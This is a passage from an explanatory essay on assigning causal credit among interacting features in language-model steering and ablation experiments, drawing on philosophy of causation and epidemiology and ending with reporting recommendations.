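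strength of C = E(C₁ and W) − E(C₀ and W)

Here E is the size of the effect, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is the level we compare it with, and W is the background. The formula gives A's solo effect if W is "B and C off" and A's removal effect if W is "B and C on".

Sober gives an example of redundancy in which Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson would have done so if Holmes had not. Holmes's shot seems to have made both all the difference and none. Northcott gives the shot a strength of 1 compared with neither man shooting, and 0 compared with Watson shooting instead.

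The definition does not divide an effect into shares. A corn plant 145 cm tall would have had no height without genes, and none without an environment. Genes and environment therefore each have a strength of 145 cm, and so do the two together. Northcott sees no paradox in this, because nobody has to add the separate strengths. But this does not answer Lewontin's objection to shares. We can state what a cause does on a given background even if no amount of the effect belongs to that cause alone.

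The size of an effect also depends on the comparison level C₀. In Northcott's invented crop data, changing the mix of fertilisers has a larger effect than changing the mix of plant breeds under one pair of alternatives (7.5 units against 2.5) and a smaller effect under another (3 against 5). In steering, C₀ is the strength from which the change is measured. A feature that adds 6 points when its strength goes from 0 to 10 might add only 1 when it goes from 5 to 10.

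### Fractions that sum to more than one

Epidemiologists often report the fraction of cases attributable to a cause, meaning the fraction that would not have occurred without it. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) use invented rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years, and assume that all differences between the rates are causal.

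| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

Among people who both smoke and drink, the rate would fall from 12 to 3 if they did not smoke, so 75% of their cases are attributable to smoking. It would fall to 4 if they did not drink, so 67% are attributable to alcohol. The fractions sum to 142% because cases that needed both causes are counted twice. The sum can grow without limit as more causes are added.

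These fractions are removal effects, expressed as percentages of the total gain of 15 points. They are 60% for A, 27% for B and 53% for C, which add up to 140%.

Because one case can have several causes, subtracting one cause's fraction from 100% therefore does not give the most that other causes could account for. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that up to 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland call this objection fallacious for the same reason.

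Separate fractions can fail to add up to the joint fraction even without interaction. In an example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, two exposures that never occur together have fractions of 17% and 37.5%, but a joint fraction of only 44%. This happens because the formula for each exposure leaves the other exposure's extra cases out of the total. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting effects in points, or as percentages of the same total.

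Two people can also credit different causes because they hold different things constant. Some strains of fowl develop yellow shanks if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic, while one who feeds different kinds of corn to one susceptible strain will think it is due to diet. Similarly, a researcher who always steers C and varies A (with B off) would find that A adds 11 points, while one who always steers A and varies C would find that C adds 5.

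#### Additive averages can hide interactions

Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, imagine two people. The first falls ill after either of two exposures, and the second only after both. Each exposure alone makes half the group ill, and both together make everyone ill. The average effects of the two exposures are exactly additive, even though the effects are not additive for either person.

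Averaging over two prompts can hide an interaction if either feature is enough on one prompt and both are needed on the other, because the two effects cancel. Epidemiologists usually can't observe the same person under all four combinations of two exposures, but researchers can run the same prompt with neither feature, each one alone, and both. They should calculate the interaction for each prompt as well as for the average score.

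### When either feature is enough

Ablation studies rely on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which something is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Mueller (2024) warns in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that this test systematically misses redundant causes. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, and either one alone would have broken it, then neither rock passes the test. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

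In GPT-2, backup heads take over when other heads fail, which is a related kind of redundancy. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated redundant causes acting simultaneously in a large language model. Each component in these models usually adds something measurable, so a perfect OR gate may be rare. Mueller still argues against tolerating missed components, because models may store some kinds of function more redundantly than others, in which case the misses would bias what researchers find.

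Mueller also warns against assuming that causal dependence passes along a chain. A boulder rolling towards a hiker makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life. But the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved. In the same way, one feature can activate a second, and the second can raise the score, even though the first has no overall effect on the score. Evidence for each link therefore does not show that the first feature contributed to the gain.

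Mueller advises ablating a component when it is active, injecting it when it is not, and counting it as a cause if either test changes the behaviour. Together, the two tests find the inputs of both OR gates and AND gates. They would still miss a feature that has an effect only when some but not all of the others are on.

#### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), replace the yes-or-no test with a number:

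degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this cause. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of those six voters has a degree of 1.

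Suppose features A and B are both on and either alone is enough to produce the effect. A becomes decisive once we switch B off, so k is 1 and A's degree of responsibility is one half. The same is true of B. If both features are needed, each is already decisive and has a degree of 1. Unlike Shapley values, the measure therefore distinguishes OR gates from AND gates.

The eleven voters' degrees of responsibility sum to 11/6 rather than 1, so they are not shares. A higher degree means that less redundancy protects the outcome. Chockler and Halpern suggest using these degrees to check that no single component is critical to a system.

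To calculate degrees of responsibility from a graded score, we must first choose a threshold, the smallest gain that counts as success. The table shows how the degrees change with this threshold when A, B and C are all on.

| Gain that counts as success | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 points | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| At least 10 points | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| At least 12 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The result also depends on which changes we allow. Suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's therefore misses. Suzy's degree is 1 if we may imagine Billy's rock still missing without her throw, and one half if we may not. Researchers face the same choice when they decide whether to freeze backup heads at their normal outputs before removing the primary heads. Freezing them makes the primary heads look more important, but puts the model in a state it would not reach by itself.

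*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the underlying definition of causation with a test from legal theory, in which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. Researchers can test sufficiency and necessity directly if they state the set and the background.

### Claims that survive interaction

"Feature A drove the gain" does not specify a comparison, so it is neither clearly true nor clearly false in the running example. The table lists five testable forms of the claim, with a true and a false version of each.

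| Form of claim | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| A suffices on a stated background | With B and C off, A is enough to gain 5 points | With B and C off, A is enough to gain all 15 points |
| A is needed within a stated set | No mask without A gains 10 points | No mask without A gains anything |
| A's effect keeps its sign | A raises accuracy in all four backgrounds | A raises accuracy by a similar amount in all four |
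| A has a given average effect | A adds 6.75 points on average, with equal weight on each background | A adds 6.75 points when steered alone |
| The gain belongs to a set | A, B and C together gain 15 points | A and C gain 15 points without B |

Claiming that a feature is sufficient takes only two runs on the same background, one with the feature and one without. The claim doesn't carry over to other backgrounds.

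Showing that A is necessary can take many more runs. Two runs are enough to show that removing A from the full set lowers the gain by 9 points. But to claim that no mask without A gains 10 points, a researcher has to test all four masks that leave A out. With 16 features there would be 32,768 such masks, so the claim about removal from the full set is usually the only practical one. In either case, an untested feature outside the set might be able to replace A.

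Philosophers have proposed something close to the third form as a definition of a positive cause. In *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation*, Sober and Papineau explain that smoking might count as a positive cause of heart attacks if it raises everyone's risk or, more modestly, if it raises at least one person's risk and lowers nobody's. A meets the stricter condition across its four backgrounds, while C meets only the weaker one because it adds nothing unless A is on.

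Effects do change sign in practice. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite research in which alcohol raised the risk of infection with the bacterium *H. pylori* for younger people and lowered it for older ones. With many features, nobody can check every background, but a random sample can support a limited claim. If a feature raises the score in all of 59 randomly chosen backgrounds, and noise is negligible, the researcher can be 95% confident that it does so in at least 95% of all backgrounds.

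To claim an average effect, the researcher needs a factorial design or a random sample of masks, and has to report how often each feature was on and how much the effect varied.

Crediting a set avoids dividing the gain among its members, but a set can interact with the features outside it. A and C together produce a gain of 11 points when B is off, while removing both from the full set reduces the gain by 9. The pair's solo effect therefore differs from its removal effect, as with a single feature. In this example, only the full set's 15-point gain avoids this ambiguity, and it still depends on the prompt, the steering strengths and everything else the experiment held constant.

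### The engineer's reply

An engineer might answer that none of this matters for choosing which feature to switch on. They need to know only what each feature would do on the current background. Northcott makes this argument using the example of a farmer who can afford new plants or a new greenhouse, but not both. The table gives the yield per plant.

| | Old greenhouse | New greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
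| Old plants | 4 | 6 |
| New plants | 8 | 2 |

The farmer has old plants in an old greenhouse, so new plants would add 4 units and a new greenhouse would add 2. The farmer should therefore buy the plants. The main effects, 0 for the plants and −2 for the greenhouse, would be misleading here because they include the bad result of combining the two purchases, which the farmer cannot afford.

The engineer is right about this decision, but the argument holds only while the background stays the same. If the farmer bought the plants this year and the greenhouse next year, the yield would rise to 8 and then fall to 2, whereas adding the two solo effects to the original yield would have predicted 10. After each change, the engineer has to measure the remaining options again, because one that looked worthless before may now be useful, as C is in the running example once A is on.

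CorrSteer's pruning step does not meet the engineer's condition, because it tests each feature alone but then uses all the features that pass at the same time. Changing the prompt can also change the background. For example, He and colleagues' reasoning feature helped far more with a direct prompt than with a step-by-step one. An engineer whose users write both kinds of prompt needs to know the feature's effect with each.

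The engineer's test also does not show why the model improved. Finding that A adds 6 points is a good reason to switch it on, but it does not show that the model would fail without A or that A works independently of other features.

### What to report

Pearce and Greenland recommend presenting the separate and joint effects of exposures, instead of only adding an interaction term to a regression. For steering and ablation, a report on a single feature should state:

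- **The background.** This includes the model, the prompts and the state of every other feature under study. If the researcher chose the feature from a larger set, the report should name that set.
- **The strength.** A steering experiment needs both the strength used and the one it is compared with, along with the layer and token positions. An ablation needs the replacement value.
- **The score and its scale.** The report should say which scale the researcher chose in advance. Giving the starting score as well lets readers check for floors and ceilings.
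- **The masks.** Readers need the score for each mask or, if there are too many, the rule for choosing masks and the error on held-out ones. A fractional design also needs its list of aliased effects.
- **The interactions, with intervals.** The report should give the background of each interaction, or the backgrounds it averages over, and say whether it uses the full change in effect or the factorial convention of half that change.

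The intervals matter because interactions are hard to measure precisely. Suppose a researcher tests each of four masks on a separate sample of 1,000 questions and accuracy is near 50%. The standard error of the interaction is then about 3.2 percentage points, so an estimate of −5 points has a 95% interval from about −11 to +1. Using the same questions for all four masks will usually narrow the interval. If it still includes both zero and large interactions, the experiment has not shown that the features are additive.

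If only four runs are possible, the most useful are the baseline, the feature alone, the full set, and the full set without the feature. These runs give the feature's solo and removal effects, and the difference between the two is the sum of the feature's interactions. If the difference is large, the feature's effect depends on the other features, but a small difference does not rule this out. Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend using interactions to judge when to trust a causal conclusion.

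With all eight runs, a report on A could read: "Steering A raised accuracy by 6 points with B and C off and by 9 points with both on. Its effect ranged from 1 to 11 points across the four on/off combinations of B and C. With C off, steering A and B together raised accuracy by 5 points less than the sum of their separate gains. With B off, steering A and C together raised it by 5 points more than the sum of their separate gains." A real report would add an interval to each number.
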